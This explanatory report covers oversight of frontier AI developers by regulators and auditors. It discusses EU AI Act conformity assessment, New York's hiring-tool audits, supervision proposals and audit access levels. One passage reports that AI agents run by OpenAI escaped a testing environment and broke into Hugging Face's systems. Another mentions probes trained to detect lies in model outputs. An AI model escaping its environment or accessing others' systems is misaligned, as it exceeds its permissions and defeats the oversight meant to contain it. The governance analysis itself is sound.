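# Bidirectional oversight between AI developers and their regulators and auditors

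## What bidirectional oversight means

Bidirectional oversight means that information, criticism and accountability run both ways between the companies that build artificial intelligence and the outside bodies that check them. In the simplest one-way arrangement, a company hands over evidence and gets back a verdict. A two-way arrangement also lets the company respond and makes someone responsible for checking those bodies.

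Suppose an auditor examines how a company protects the weights of its newest model, the trained numbers needed to run a copy. The auditor's draft report states that 60 employees can download them. The company replies that 25 of those accounts belonged to people who had left and were closed in March, and cites its logs as proof. The auditor reads the logs, corrects the number, keeps the conclusion that access is too wide, and prints the company's objection next to it. A year later, an oversight board that takes no money from either of them reviews the auditor's file and repeats part of the work to check whether the auditor corrected an error or gave in to a customer.

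The case is invented, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes almost every step of it. Under its proposals, companies could correct factual errors in draft findings, and their responses would go on the record. Unresolved disputes would go to a process such as arbitration, and a separate body would audit the auditors.

### The parties and the basic terms

Only a few companies count as developers here. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier AI if it is general-purpose and performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. They define a developer as a company that trains such models from scratch or significantly extends what they can do, for instance by further training or by giving a model tools. A company that only builds a product on top of someone else's model is not a developer under this definition.

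Overseers differ mainly in where their power comes from. A regulator can legally demand documents and punish a refusal. A government testing institute may have no such power. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models by agreement with developers. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have joined Anthropic and OpenAI in giving CAISI access to unreleased models. It also reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 assessments, some on versions with safety guardrails turned down so that testers could probe further. A private auditor works under a contract. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually negotiate these contracts one by one, keep the terms confidential, and can substantially influence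 the timing, scope and publication of the work.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight from control. Control happens before or during a system's operation, at the level of engineering and management, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and involves detecting failures, repairing them and giving people reasons to prevent the next one. For example, a programmed limit on what a model may do is control. Red-teaming, in which a team attacks a model before release to find its weaknesses, is oversight, because finding a weakness doesn't prevent a failure until someone changes the system.

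Manheim and Homewood's point about supervising AI systems also applies to companies. An outside auditor can discover that a safeguard fails, but only the developer can fix it, so a finding that never reaches the developer's engineers does little for safety unless it moves a regulator or a customer to act. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) instead combines the two ideas, defining oversight as both understanding a process and exercising control over it. It also distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight an organisation achieves, since a company with plenty of experts and monitoring tools may still skip the work to save money.

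Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the standards that apply to it. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk that draws on what she estimates as hundreds of assessment efforts, Bogen found that people use "audit", "red teaming", "evaluation" and "impact assessment" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for very different activities. She sorts these activities by how open-ended the inquiry is and how independent the inquirer is. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of automated hiring tools against one specific measure of bias, so these audits are narrow and fairly independent. A company's own red-teaming before a release has a wide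 scope and little independence. Bogen also says that people with no ties to a company are free to criticise it but often lack the access they would need to verify what it tells them. That is one reason to want a working relationship between overseer and developer.

Certification is narrower than an audit. An authorised body decides that a product or an organisation meets a fixed standard, and the decision usually opens a market or confers a mark of quality. Supervision is wider, and it continues over time. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, supervisors are regulatory staff who have both powers to gather information and significant discretion over what to do with it. Bank supervisors are the usual model; GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* lists among their powers reading internal documents, interviewing employees at all levels and requiring changes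 when they spot a worrying pattern. (Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" for control and oversight taken together. From here on the word has the banking sense.)

### A phrase without a settled meaning

The phrase "bidirectional oversight" has no settled definition, and no school of thought goes by that name. The nearest use concerns only information and comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes information sharing among developers, researchers and governments as "typically bidirectional", and incident reporting to an authority as "generally unidirectional".

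The reason for that contrast is that sharing depends on trust. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses value if companies fear that what they share will bring a penalty or a lawsuit. It therefore advises governments not to let participation in a sharing scheme trigger a duty to report. The two-way channel thus stays open largely because nobody is punished for what they share through it. The Forum has piloted its own sharing agreement only among its members, and is still exploring how to include governments.

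Other uses are looser. A forum post, *the key bottleneck for effective ai governance*, says that policymakers and technical researchers lack "direct bidirectional information flows". *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), a paper on AI bias, describes accountability as including "dynamic, reciprocal relationships among stakeholders". Both phrases are used in passing, and neither names a procedure.

"Bidirectional" has a better-established use in AI research, where it concerns people and machines. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed more than 400 papers and proposed that the term cover both the familiar project of making AI systems pursue human goals and values and the project of helping people understand, criticise and adapt to AI. *Co-Alignment* (2025) tests this mutual adaptation with simulated human partners. Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond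 Procedural Compliance*, come closest to the phrase "bidirectional oversight" when they write that oversight "functions in both directions", meaning that people's clicks, data and choices shape the AI systems those people oversee.

In all of that work one of the two parties is a machine, while a developer and its overseer are both organisations with budgets, lawyers and reputations to protect. The two senses sometimes overlap. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, gives a healthcare example in which the overseers include regulators and accreditation bodies with authority to order retraining or withdraw certification. But they oversee an AI system in use, whereas an auditor of a frontier developer must also judge how the company makes decisions and whether its claims are true.

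### A working definition

The definition that follows is this report's own synthesis, assembled from writing on audits, supervision and accountability. Bidirectional oversight is oversight of a developer by an outside body that has some or all of these four features:

1. Information and findings return to the developer.
2. The developer can contest a finding before it takes effect.
3. The overseer answers to someone for its own work.
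4. Whoever writes the rules revises them from what both sides learn.

An arrangement can have one of these without the others. When governments test models before release, for example, findings return to the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that AISI and CAISI identified safety problems in models and that the developers fixed them before release. The AI Security Institute says its work with developers has two purposes, to help them strengthen their security and to inform governments. None of this requires an appeal procedure or a body that inspects the institutes.

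Returning a finding does not guarantee that anyone acts on it, either. Bogen has seen assessments uncover problems that the people responsible found interesting and then dismissed. She recommends deciding in advance what will follow from each possible conclusion.

In the hypothetical case of the 60 accounts, the auditor shares a draft, the company disputes it and a board reviews the auditor, but the rules don't change. The case would include revision if the board noticed that auditors and companies kept disagreeing about dormant accounts, and rewrote the audit criteria to specify which ones count.

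Two-way accountability is much stronger than two-way information. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) borrows a definition from the study of government, under which an agent is accountable to a forum if the forum can request information about the agent's actions, discuss that information with the agent, and sanction the agent. Kun's example is Magna Carta. Clause 61 allowed four of 25 elected barons to bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, and all 25 could enforce the charter "with all their might". Without the threat of force, the barons would have had only the right to discuss their complaints with him. "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability," Kun writes. He notes that one political scientist, Lindberg, defines accountability more narrowly and counts only sanctions for failing to answer the forum's questions properly.

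On either view, if a testing institute and a developer swap findings and technical data but either is free to leave the arrangement, they have little more than a two-way exchange of information. Two-way accountability would need someone able to impose consequences on the developer for ignoring a serious finding and on the overseer for issuing a careless or biased one.

The word "bidirectional" is slightly misleading about who should hold the overseer to account, because an overseer that answers to a court or a public body does not thereby answer to the developer. The developer may lodge an appeal, but the judges decide it and may rule for the overseer. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, make recognised authority one of the conditions of accountability, and a developer has no such authority over its regulator.

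When a developer has power over its overseer, the overseer becomes dependent on it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor whose fee is the same whatever it finds may still fear losing the next contract, or its access to the company, after an unwelcome report. Influence runs both ways in that relationship, but the developer's influence gives the auditor a reason to overlook problems. An auditor that fears its client does not meet the definition, which requires the overseer to answer to a third party.

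Overseers may not need to be answerable to be effective. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* describes supervisors as having real power, sometimes with limited accountability, and often using it well. The four features describe a type of arrangement. Whether more of each would make AI safer is an empirical question, and the answer may differ by feature.

### Where the idea comes from

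Bidirectional oversight descends mainly from responsive regulation, which Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) set out for business regulation in general in *Responsive regulation*. A responsive regulator fits its reaction to how a company behaves. Braithwaite pictures the options as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with inexpensive, cooperative measures and moves up towards coercion when these fail. The company cooperates at the base because it knows the regulator can escalate. He also wants a third party in the process, an arrangement he calls tripartism. Braithwaite argues that without one, money will capture the regulator, so that its decisions favour the industry it oversees.

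In *The essence of responsive regulation*, Braithwaite (2011) offers rules of thumb that regulators, businesses and non-governmental organisations can apply "in seeking to regulate one another". This is about as close as this older literature comes to bidirectional oversight. In *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, Mascini (2013) complains that later scholars largely reduced responsive regulation to its pyramid and neglected the questions of value central to Ayres and Braithwaite.

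Writers on AI discuss parts of the same idea under several names, including supervision and frontier AI auditing. Co-governance would give affected groups, as well as companies and officials, a say in the rules. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose private regulators that governments license and developers pay. AI Frontiers' critical article *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* groups their proposal with plans for independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed private bodies that would compete to certify developers against safety outcomes chosen by the state. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) argues for an audit oversight board with power to discipline auditors. Under the "Dynamic Governance Model", which one of its designers describes in IMPO's *How Government and Industry Can Make AI Safer Without Hindering Innovation*, lawmakers choose a policy goal,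 and experts from government and industry then work out together how to judge whether companies meet it.

An arrangement's name does not reliably indicate which features it has. Licensing and oversight boards affect whether the overseer is answerable, while a partnership on standards affects how the rules change. A government could license private regulators strictly and still leave developers no way to dispute a finding.

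## How one-way certification works and where it differs

Certification is the closest thing to pure one-way oversight in current practice. The European Union's AI Act has a detailed certification scheme, called conformity assessment, for "high-risk" systems. These are mostly systems for sensitive areas such as hiring, policing and biometrics, or safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. The label depends on the use, so a general-purpose model isn't high-risk in itself, and the Act has separate rules for such models.

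The scheme can still apply to a frontier developer if another company turns the developer's general-purpose system into a high-risk one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, then requires the developer to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The developer is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

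### The route to a certificate

Suppose a company wants to sell a system that recognises the faces of banned supporters in a stadium crowd. The Act calls this company the provider. The provider goes to a notified body for an outside assessment. A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out these assessments.

Work on the standard begins long before the company applies. The Act states its requirements in general terms, and two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, turn them into technical specifications. The European Commission then compares each finished standard with the law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard that reflects the law accurately is cited in the EU's Official Journal and gains a "presumption of conformity". Authorities then assume that a company following the standard has met the matching legal requirement,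 unless someone shows otherwise.

The first such standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, the internal procedures a provider uses to control design, testing and documentation. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 12 July 2026 as the date it was adopted and 14 October as the date it takes legal effect. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first parts of a larger set that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

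The European Commission's *Annex VII*, its online text of that part of the Act, describes the rest of the procedure. The company files its system's technical documentation, a description of its quality management and a written declaration that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. The notified body reads these and, where necessary, gets full access to the company's training and testing data sets. It can ask for more evidence or more tests. If the company's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it runs its own.

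The notified body can request access to the model itself, including its parameters, only after exhausting every other reasonable way of verifying conformity, and it must give reasons for the request. This order suits a product that its documentation fully describes, but it suits AI less well. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) agree with researchers who think that an auditor who can only query a system and observe its outputs has too little information.

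If the system conforms, the notified body issues a certificate, with conditions if necessary. Otherwise, it must refuse and give detailed reasons. If the problem is the training data, the notified body must explain what was wrong with the data, and the company must retrain the system before applying again.

The notified body's work continues after the system goes on sale. It carries out periodic audits, may enter the premises where the company designs and tests its systems, and sends the company a report. The company must tell the notified body about any change that could affect the system's compliance or its intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or require a new assessment. The European Commission's *Article 44* would limit the stadium system's certificate to four years, and a certificate for AI in a regulated product to five. If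 the system no longer meets the requirements, the notified body suspends, restricts or withdraws the certificate, unless the company fixes the fault by a deadline.

So even the Annex VII procedure is partly two-way. The company learns why it failed, receives the audit reports and can appeal against the notified body's decisions. But the procedure has no step at which the company can see and correct a draft assessment. The notified body may ask about a doubtful point while it examines the file. If the assessor misreads the company's logs and doesn't ask about them, the company will learn of the mistake when it is refused certification.

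### Who needs an outside assessor, and from when

Many providers of high-risk systems will never deal with a notified body, so nobody outside the company can block the system before it goes on sale. The Act's Annex III lists eight sensitive areas, and under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers in seven of them, including employment, education and law enforcement, assess themselves. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the relevant annex, the provider verifies its own quality management, examines its documentation against the requirements and checks its design and development process.

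The stadium company falls in the eighth area, biometrics. It may choose between self-assessment and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request, or the Commission's own substitute specifications. It must use a notified body if neither exists or if it has followed a standard only in part. EN 18286 would not be enough to give it the choice, because it covers how the company manages its work, and the choice depends on standards for the system itself, on matters such as data quality and accuracy. If the customer were a police force or an immigration authority, a public market surveillance authority would do the notified body's job.

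AI inside a regulated product goes through the assessment procedure in the law for that product. Some of those laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment. Under the amended text of the European Union's AI Act, a manufacturer can do so only if it has applied standards or specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

A frontier developer that built the stadium system on its own model would instead apply to the Commission, whose AI Office is responsible for assessing such systems. The Commission would delegate the assessment to a notified body and could end the delegation at once if the work was inadequate. The developer would still pay the notified body directly but, unlike under the auditee-pays model, would not choose it.

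No provider has to go through any of this yet. The amending law moved the start of the obligations from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the eight sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

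The delay happened mainly because the standards were late, though national authorities were late too. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, points out that under the old timetable companies would have had to prove compliance without finished benchmarks. This dependence on standards is a weakness peculiar to certification. An assessor has nothing to compare the evidence with until the standard is finished, whereas a supervisor with general powers can start asking questions on the first day.

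### Requirements that take shape during training

Certification can begin before the product and the standard are finished. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes an approval scheme for frontier models in which the developer and the regulator deal with each other from before training until after release. The scheme is based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft.

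A developer enters the scheme when it plans to train a model using more computing power than some large threshold. The developer needs a training authorisation before training starts. This document records the details of the model, a timetable and estimates of how the model's capabilities will progress. The regulator verifies the safety and security measures that it and the developer have agreed on.

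While the regulator monitors the model's training, it also writes a list of specific requirements for legal release, called the certification basis. For each requirement, the developer plans a set of experiments to show that the model meets it. The experiments are run after training, and the regulator checks the results against the list. A model that meets every requirement gets a deployment card, which states the conditions of legal release and the safety measures that the developer must maintain afterwards.

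Suppose a model halfway through training turns out to be much better at chemistry than its developer estimated. An assessor using a fixed standard from the previous year might have no test for that, but under Salvador's scheme the regulator could add a requirement while there was still time to design an experiment for it. Salvador recommends estimating capabilities at checkpoints during training, partly to find out how predictable this progress is.

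The scheme therefore has some features of two-way oversight, which differs from certification in degree rather than in kind. The developer and regulator exchange information for months, and the requirements depend on what both learn about the particular model. The scheme is still certification, because the regulator alone makes the final decision and the developer may not release the model without approval.

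The joint drafting also has a drawback, because a developer that plans its own experiments has a reason to choose ones that its model will pass, and only a regulator with considerable expertise would notice. Salvador counts creating reliable experiments among the main obstacles to his scheme, along with writing a list of requirements complete enough to guarantee that a model is ready. He also worries that developers will use models internally without approval, and that a computing-power threshold may be a poor way to identify dangerous models. The scheme depends on testing methods that he considers unfinished, and his most urgent recommendations include better methods of evaluation and an early start on defining when a model is ready for release.

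He supports the comparison with aviation by citing two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. This impressive record is weaker evidence for certification than it looks, because it reflects pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control as well as the approval of aircraft types. It also excludes the 346 people who died abroad in two crashes of the FAA-certified Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019.

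### New York's audits of hiring tools

The EU's scheme has yet to start, so evidence about how one-way checks of AI work in practice has to come from smaller laws. New York City has enforced one, Local Law 144, since July 2023. Employers may use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions only if the tool has had a narrow but independent bias audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that they use the tool.

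The audit mainly calculates the ratio between different groups' selection rates. If a tool passes 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the ratio for women is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 commonly treated as a warning sign in American employment practice. The law sets no pass mark, and a bad ratio does not oblige the employer to change the tool or stop using it. This makes the audit weaker than certification, where an assessor can refuse to issue a certificate. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) similarly summarises the research on the law as finding that it established compliance with a procedure and left other mechanisms to repair any harm.

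*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), an early study, found little evidence that employers were following even the procedure. Its 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

Those counts do not prove that the other employers broke the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement and lets each employer decide whether its own tool does so. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may have concluded that its tool falls outside the law, or may be in breach, and an outsider can't tell which. Nearly all of the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. Those tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have found reasons not to publish.

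In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller published an audit that pointed to problems with enforcement by the city department in charge of the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. They also placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three quarters of the calls never reached the department.

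The law seems to have failed mostly for reasons other than its one-way design. Employers could decide that it didn't apply to them, they had no duty to act on a bad audit result, and the department rarely found violations. Giving employers a right of reply would not have fixed any of these problems, and they already had too much discretion under the law. One part of the failure does fit the complaint about one-way design. Audit results were posted on a web page rather than sent to anyone responsible for comparing them, so the city had no routine way to learn from them that its definition was allowing employers to avoid the law.

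Under the EU's AI Act, a provider may also decide for itself that a system in a sensitive area poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. But it must document that conclusion before the system goes on sale, show the document to authorities on request and enter the system in a public EU database. Cooley notes that the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement and that the legislators refused. With such a register, New York's investigators could have distinguished at least some of the employers that had claimed an exemption from those that had done nothing. But New York requires an independent auditor for hiring tools, while the EU will let their makers assess themselves.

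### What goes wrong with certificates

The most common complaint is that a certificate goes out of date when the model changes. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring a new assessment after a substantial modification and by allowing providers whose systems continue to learn after release to have planned changes approved in advance. These rules work best when the change is visible and comes from the provider.

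They work less well when the system stays the same and the world around it changes. A new way of tricking face-recognition software could make the stadium system unsafe overnight, although the company hadn't altered a line of code. Nothing in the Act's rules on modification would then trigger a new assessment. The notified body would have to notice the problem itself, perhaps at the next periodic audit. Four years is a long time in this field. Salvador reports that GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, answered 32.4% of the questions correctly on a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing yields 25%, and that by 2024 Google's Gemini Ultra answered 90%. (Audit findings can also expire when conditions change, so the problem isn't confined to certificates.)

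Fixed criteria also encourage companies to do no more than meet them. For example, in 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a treatment for strep throat, after it passed the company laboratory's checks for flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody had tested it for toxicity, and it contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. More than 100 people died, which led to modern American drug regulation.

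Hartmann and colleagues distinguish conformity assessments, which aim to establish compliance with a standard or law, from outside audits by researchers, journalists and civil society groups, which aim to uncover harm. Only the outside auditors can be expected to look for a harm that the standard omits. Hartmann and colleagues criticize the AI Act for giving these auditors no right of access to data or models, even for high-risk systems. Much of their argument concerns the public's access rather than the developer's right to respond, so it supports wider oversight more directly than two-way oversight.

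The most important complaint here is that assessors may learn things that never reach the people who write the rules. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies* gives the relevant text of the AI Act. A notified body must tell its national authority about every certificate it issues, refuses, restricts or withdraws. It must also tell other notified bodies about refusals and withdrawals, and share relevant information about negative results with those that assess the same types of system. These duties spread information about bad systems, but they don't cover every problem an assessor might find. If systems keep passing an accuracy requirement but still misidentify people in poor light, the fault lies in the standard. There is then no refusal to report, and the article does not require the assessor to tell CEN, CENELEC or the Commission about the problem. Where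 providers assess themselves, there is no outside assessor to notice it.

The Commission can amend the assessment procedures and extend the use of notified bodies to more areas. When it considers extending their use, it must take account of how well self-assessment has worked, and it would have to collect that evidence by other means. Comments on the standards can also take a while to have an effect. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a fast track for AI standards. If a draft wins enough support at the consultation stage, the organisations skip the formal vote, publish it, and deal with the comments in the next version. They call this exceptional and temporary.

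### What certificates do well

A company facing certification knows in advance what it will have to prove. CEN-CENELEC argues that harmonised standards create legal certainty and help turn regulation into usable engineering practice. As a standards body it has an interest in saying so, but the point is a good one. An engineer can design a logging system to a written specification more easily than to the expectations of a supervisor who may change his mind or be replaced by a stricter colleague.

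Certification also gives the assessor a clear power to refuse. The company can't sell without the certificate, so the assessor doesn't have to persuade it or prove in court that the product will do harm. Salvador's history of drug regulation shows how much harm this power can prevent. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration, rejected the application for thalidomide, which later turned out to cause birth defects. The drug caused 17 abnormal births in the United States and thousands elsewhere.

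The same history shows that a regulator needs time and evidence to use the power to refuse approval. The 1938 law gave the agency only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug and did not let it verify whether new drugs worked. After thalidomide, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials for safety and effectiveness. AI assessors will need similar time and evidence, and where the AI Act relies on self-assessment, they have no power to refuse.

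Equal treatment is easier with a written standard. Two companies with the same system should get the same answer, and if they don't, the company that was refused can check the notified body's reasons against the standard. In continuing supervision, an official may be lenient with one company and strict with its rival for reasons that neither can see. The ban on filing the same application with two notified bodies also helps, because it stops a company from running two assessments at once and keeping the more favorable one, though the company can still choose a body with a reputation for leniency.

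Certification leaves less room for private bargaining than the confidential contracts that now govern most audits of frontier developers, because a developer cannot negotiate with a notified body about which legal requirements apply.

Some of the bargaining moves to the committees that write the standards. After a complaint, the European Ombudsman has opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability when it adopts AI standards. But competitors can also use a concession that a company wins in a standard, and anyone who reads the text can see it, unlike a concession in a confidential contract. Salvador's scheme loses part of this advantage because its requirements emerge from talks about a single model.

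### The two types side by side

The table compares two ideal types, but real regimes mix them. The AI Act adds reasons, audits and appeals to a certificate, and *Certified Safe* adds joint planning. The two-way column assumes the four features in the working definition and no others. None of these is a power to stop a release, so without a separate legal veto, a two-way regime could be well informed and fair but still unable to stop one.

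| | Pure certificate | Pure two-way regime |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | One decision before release, valid for a fixed term | Continuous contact before and after release |
| Information flow | Company files evidence and receives a verdict | Findings go back to the company, and lessons from both sides go to the rule-maker |
| Discretion | Little: the assessor applies a written standard | Wide: the overseer chooses what to examine and how to respond |
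| Contestability | None within the assessment: the company can only apply again | The company can dispute a finding before it takes effect |
| Who may stop a release | The assessor, by refusing | Nobody, unless a law separately grants the power |
| Cost | Mostly fees and paperwork, which a company can estimate in advance | Expert staff on both sides for as long as the company operates |
| Typical failure | A valid certificate for a system that has become unsafe, or that the standard never tested properly | Endless discussion, or an overseer that grows too close to the company |

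## Information that flows both ways: supervision, access and feedback

An AI developer's overseer needs a steady supply of information, and nearly all of it comes from inside the company. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose what developers should report and who should receive it. Only governments would learn about current and planned training runs, since those details are commercially sensitive. Governments, other developers and outside experts would all receive test results, evidence of dangerous abilities, and accounts of incidents, near misses and safeguards. Kolt and colleagues admit that these categories can overlap. Information about a new way of aligning a model, for instance, describes both a safeguard and an ability, so it isn't clear who should get it.

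### What developers hand over

Incident notices are the most urgent kind of report, but a law can define "incident" so narrowly that serious ones escape it. When AI agents run by OpenAI got out of a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California's reporting law did not apply. The law covers only events such as deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from a model's behaviour outside a test, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

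They also describe the only outside investigation of the breach. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not add questions to follow up on what they found, and they could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

Auditors can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an auditor sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access covers all of them, including the weights. Auditors can also learn things from documents and interviews that they cannot learn from prompting. A release checklist lists the tests the company meant to run, a decision log records who waived a test, and an engineer may explain that staff ignore the checklist during launch week.

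How much deeper access helps depends on what the auditor is looking for. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how deep into a model the probe had access, how many queries it could make and how large it was. When the probe estimated how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people, extra queries and a larger probe helped more than internal access. Internal access was decisive when the probe had to detect whether a developer had replaced a model's real answer with its answer to a different input. When the probe had to detect lies in the output of four large language models, the first layer of internal access was crucial and deeper layers added little.

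A developer that won't open its model could therefore offer an auditor more queries or computing power instead. That would be a fair trade for some audits, but a poor one if the auditor suspected the developer of cheating. The fairness and manipulation results come from small classifiers that the researchers built themselves, and they trained all the probes on examples whose correct answers they already knew. An auditor of a frontier model rarely has such answers, so the exact trade-offs between access, queries and computing power probably won't carry over.

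### Officials who can ask and act

A developer that shares information by agreement can stop sharing it. Peter Wills, writing for GovAI, proposes removing that choice with a law that would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a threshold amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports on the developer's activities, safety measures and test results, and could ask for more information whenever something worried them. They could also sit in on internal meetings and find out about models that the company was using itself but had not announced.

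Wills also describes how supervisors could escalate their response to what they find. They might start with informal guidance and pass on good safety practice from one developer to another. If that failed, they could require changes, delay a launch or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. Supervisors need both the power to gather information and the discretion to act on it. An official who can read everything but only enforce fixed rules has to ignore a danger that the rules don't mention. Giving officials wide powers but little information would leave them guessing when to use those powers.

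Say a weekly report reveals that a company lets its newest model run experiments overnight without the monitoring it uses on public products. No rule forbids this. The supervisor asks why, learns that the monitoring slows the experiments down, and advises the company to switch it on anyway. If it is still off three weeks later, the supervisor orders the company to switch it on. Under pure certification the question might never come up, because the company isn't selling anything.

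Wills accepts many of the critics' objections. Supervisors' discretion fits awkwardly with the rule of law and can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions. Overzealous supervisors could block useful inventions, while others could defer too much to companies that might pay them far more than the government does. Companies may struggle to work out what compliance requires. The supervisor's remit may grow until the worst risks get less attention. Its files would also attract hackers.

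Because of these drawbacks, Wills's longer treatment, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, reserves supervision for cases where no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of official discretion, and supervision could achieve it. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The last is the most doubtful, since it depends on governments hiring people who understand the models. He argues that public service and real decision-making authority can make up for lower pay. The faults that government testers have found in frontier systems, described below, suggest that he is right at least for small teams.

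Supervision could also be a step towards detailed rules. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose starting with broad principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and making the requirements more specific as regulators learn. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that regulators can judge a practice more easily than they can prescribe one. They accept that a regime with more rules might be better where those assumptions fail.

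### Continuous and dedicated supervision

Bank and nuclear regulators practise more intensive supervision that is continuous and dedicated, and this approach could also apply to frontier AI.

Under continuous supervision, large American banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and examiners periodically study one subject in depth. Software can scan some of the data as it arrives, but only if every bank supplies it in the same format. Supervisors therefore also hold regular meetings, where they can ask managers how they became comfortable with a decision. The argument for continuous oversight of AI is that a model may be dangerous long before anyone sells it. A developer can use its newest model for months to write code and run research, and an overseer that examines models only before release would miss this use.

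Dedicated supervision means assigning staff to a single company. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 staff working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. A team that studies one company for years learns how its systems fit together and whose assurances to trust. Both sides also know they will keep meeting, so the company has a reason not to hide things and the officials have a reason not to make pointless demands. The team doesn't have to be based on site. American nuclear inspectors have offices at power plants because they need to see the equipment, but British bank supervisors mostly don't have offices at the banks they supervise.

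All this is expensive, so it suits an industry with only a few important companies. Frontier AI is like that now, but that may change if powerful models become cheaper to build.

Supervisors who focus on single companies can also miss risks that involve several of them. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics said supervisors had examined banks one at a time and overlooked the risks they posed to each other. Supervisors responded by running stress tests and examining a single theme across several banks. An AI supervisor would need something similar to notice, for example, that three developers relied on the same faulty monitoring tool. Even a team of 20 mostly reads what the company has selected for it, and years of contact increase the danger of capture. Rotating staff between companies reduces that danger, but the team loses some of the knowledge that made it useful.

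### How much an audit can establish

A private auditor can't compel answers and sees only what its contract allows, so anyone who relies on its report needs to know how much it saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The table gives the levels' main features and the readiness dates Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What can escape the auditor | Estimated readiness |
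|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Prompts to several versions of a system, some internal documents, a few interviews | One system has no glaring problem | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out, gaps between paperwork and practice, any deliberate concealment | Feasible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Some model internals, samples of training and testing logs, decision records, interviews across departments | The company's own tests are reproducible, and it followed its procedures where the auditor looked | Problems where the auditor didn't look, secret training runs, skilled fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
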